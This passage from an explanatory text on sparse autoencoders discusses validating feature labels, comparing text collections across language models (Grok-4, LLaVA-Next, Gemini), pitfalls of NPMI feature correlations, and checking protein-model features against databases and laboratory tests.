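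People should also label some of the texts to check that the description is clear. Another feature from the speeches is described as criticism of inaction or lack of progress by Congress. Its examples include direct complaints about Congress and the saying that evil triumphs when good men do nothing. Someone labelling the speeches would have to decide whether a general remark like this counts. Social scientists face the same problem when they label texts by hand or use a topic model.

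None of these checks shows that a concept causes the outcome. Ablating a feature wouldn't show this either, because it changes the embeddings but has no effect on readers. To find out whether surprise attracts readers, a newspaper could write a surprising and an unsurprising headline for the same article and show each to a randomly chosen group of readers. This is Holland's statistical solution, and it doesn't require access to the network's activations.

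### Comparing collections of text

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE to find differences between collections of documents. They ran each document through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded every feature's highest activation across the document's tokens. They then calculated the share of documents in each collection that activated a feature, and ranked the features by how much this share differed between collections.

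They first tried cases where the true difference was known, including film descriptions sorted by genre and responses that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference, scoring 1 for the same idea, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. The average score was 0.75 for films and 0.8 for tones. The top feature for romance was about whether two characters will get together, which fits the genre well. The top feature for musicals was about developing a creative scenario, which GPT-5 rated as unrelated.

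For collections without a known answer, the team wrote new descriptions for the top 200 features, and a language model turned them into at most ten hypotheses. Another language-model judge then checked each response for each proposed property. These were among the largest confirmed differences:

| Comparison | Differences in the share of responses |
|---|---|
| Grok-4 and nine other leading models | Grok-4 more often invited interaction (+46 points) and clarified ambiguities (+20 points) |
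| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B, the model it was built from | LLaVA-Next more often inserted odd words such as "everybody" or "nobody" (+8.6 points) and was more often sarcastic (+5 points) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a message that it is being evaluated | The message led to more structured thinking (+19 points) and more formal definitions (+18 points) |

In one of the Grok-4 examples, a riddle describes eggs in a carton but asks how many have left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket and offered several interpretations.

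Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Grok-4 results. With 1,000 responses from each of two models, the standard error of the difference is at most about 2.2 percentage points. If none of the SAE's 65,536 features truly differed between the models, the largest observed difference would typically be no more than about 10 points. However, the judge checked the same responses that had suggested the hypotheses, which tests whether the descriptions are accurate but not whether the differences would appear on other kinds of prompts.

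The team compared the SAE with two methods that ask a language model to list differences directly. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences and took between a half and an eighth as many tokens to produce. But the SAE tended to find specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while the language models proposed broader qualities, such as flawed reasoning. A small difference in how often a model reasons badly could matter more than a large difference in how often it asks clarifying questions.

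The SAE can also miss differences when its features lack descriptions. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features, possibly because Goodfire, which made the SAE, had removed many of the harmful ones, which are the features most needed in an audit for harmful content.

Researchers could not learn why Grok-4 asks more questions by ablating a feature in Llama, because Llama only read the answers. But the Gemini comparison is an experiment on the model under study, since the researchers changed Gemini's instructions and used the SAE to measure the result. They could test whether the word "evaluated" matters by comparing the message with an equally short but irrelevant one. Researchers can therefore rerun the process that produced a language model's text even without access to the model's activations.

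### Correlations and topic models

Jiang and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that often occur in the same documents. They scored the pairs with NPMI, which topic modellers apply to pairs of words, and excluded pairs with similar descriptions, such as "dog" and "pet". As a test, they added ten texts with planted correlations to 990 ordinary ones. The planted pairs included Croatian with emojis and baseball rules with slang. The SAE method recovered the pairs, while a language model found them inconsistently when the team shuffled the texts.

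The team searched for correlated pairs in 5,000 internet comments and 5,000 texts from the Pile, a large training collection, and checked each correlation by having a language-model judge relabel a subset of the texts. The SAE's pairs generally scored higher on this check than those from a correlated topic model or a language model. This supports using SAEs for such searches, although the comparison partly reflects how the team chose the pairs. For example, the team kept SAE pairs with scores above 0.6 but asked the language model to include correlations "even if small".

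NPMI can also be high by chance when there are so many features. If two features are each active in only one document, and it is the same document, their NPMI is 1, the highest possible score. Suppose 10,000 features are each active in one randomly chosen document out of 5,000. Of the roughly 50 million pairs, about 10,000 would get a perfect score by chance. Most of these would also pass the filter for dissimilar descriptions, because chance pairs are rarely about related things. Labelling the same documents again could confirm that two features occur together without revealing that this was a coincidence. Researchers can avoid most of these errors by requiring each pair to share several documents and then checking for the correlation in new documents.

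Some of the correlations reflected where the texts came from. Features for questions and answers occurred with features for software because the Pile contains many discussions from Stack Exchange. This correlation is real in the Pile, but it isn't evidence of how people ask questions in general.

The same approach can produce hypotheses about a network from its training data. Jiang and colleagues found that maths prompts in a particular format led the model Tulu-3 to write "I hope it is correct". Anyone with access to the model can test this by giving it the same problems with and without the format.

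### Proteins and genomes

In biology, researchers can sometimes compare a feature with a physical object. For example, a protein language model can treat each amino acid in a protein's chain as a token, and databases record what is known about many positions in these chains, such as which ones bind a metal. Peng and colleagues cite 2025 SAE work on biological models by Simon and Zou, Adams and colleagues, and Brixi and colleagues.

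Suppose a feature is active at 50 positions in a set of proteins, and a database lists 40 of them as zinc-binding sites. If the database lists 80 zinc-binding sites in these proteins, the feature has a precision of 80%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 0.62. This is the same kind of observational check as comparing a text feature with labels, and the score depends on how complete the database is.

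The remaining ten positions may be mistakes, or they may be zinc-binding sites that no one has recorded. A laboratory can test this by changing the amino acids at these positions and measuring whether the protein still binds zinc. Topic modelling has no comparable experiment, so people can only discuss whether the label fits a text about jazz.

Even a successful laboratory experiment would leave some claims about the network untested:

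| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature is active at known zinc-binding sites | Compare it with the database |
| An unlisted position where it is active also binds zinc | Change the amino acid in the laboratory and measure binding |
| The model uses the feature to make its predictions | Ablate or steer the feature in the model |
| The feature is one of the model's basic units | No physical test is available |

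Conversely, ablation could show that the model relies heavily on a feature that reflects only an error in its training data. The overlap between pathway features in the single-cell network described earlier is evidence only about how that network combines those features. Someone would have to disable the genes in cells to find out whether they overlap in the same way.
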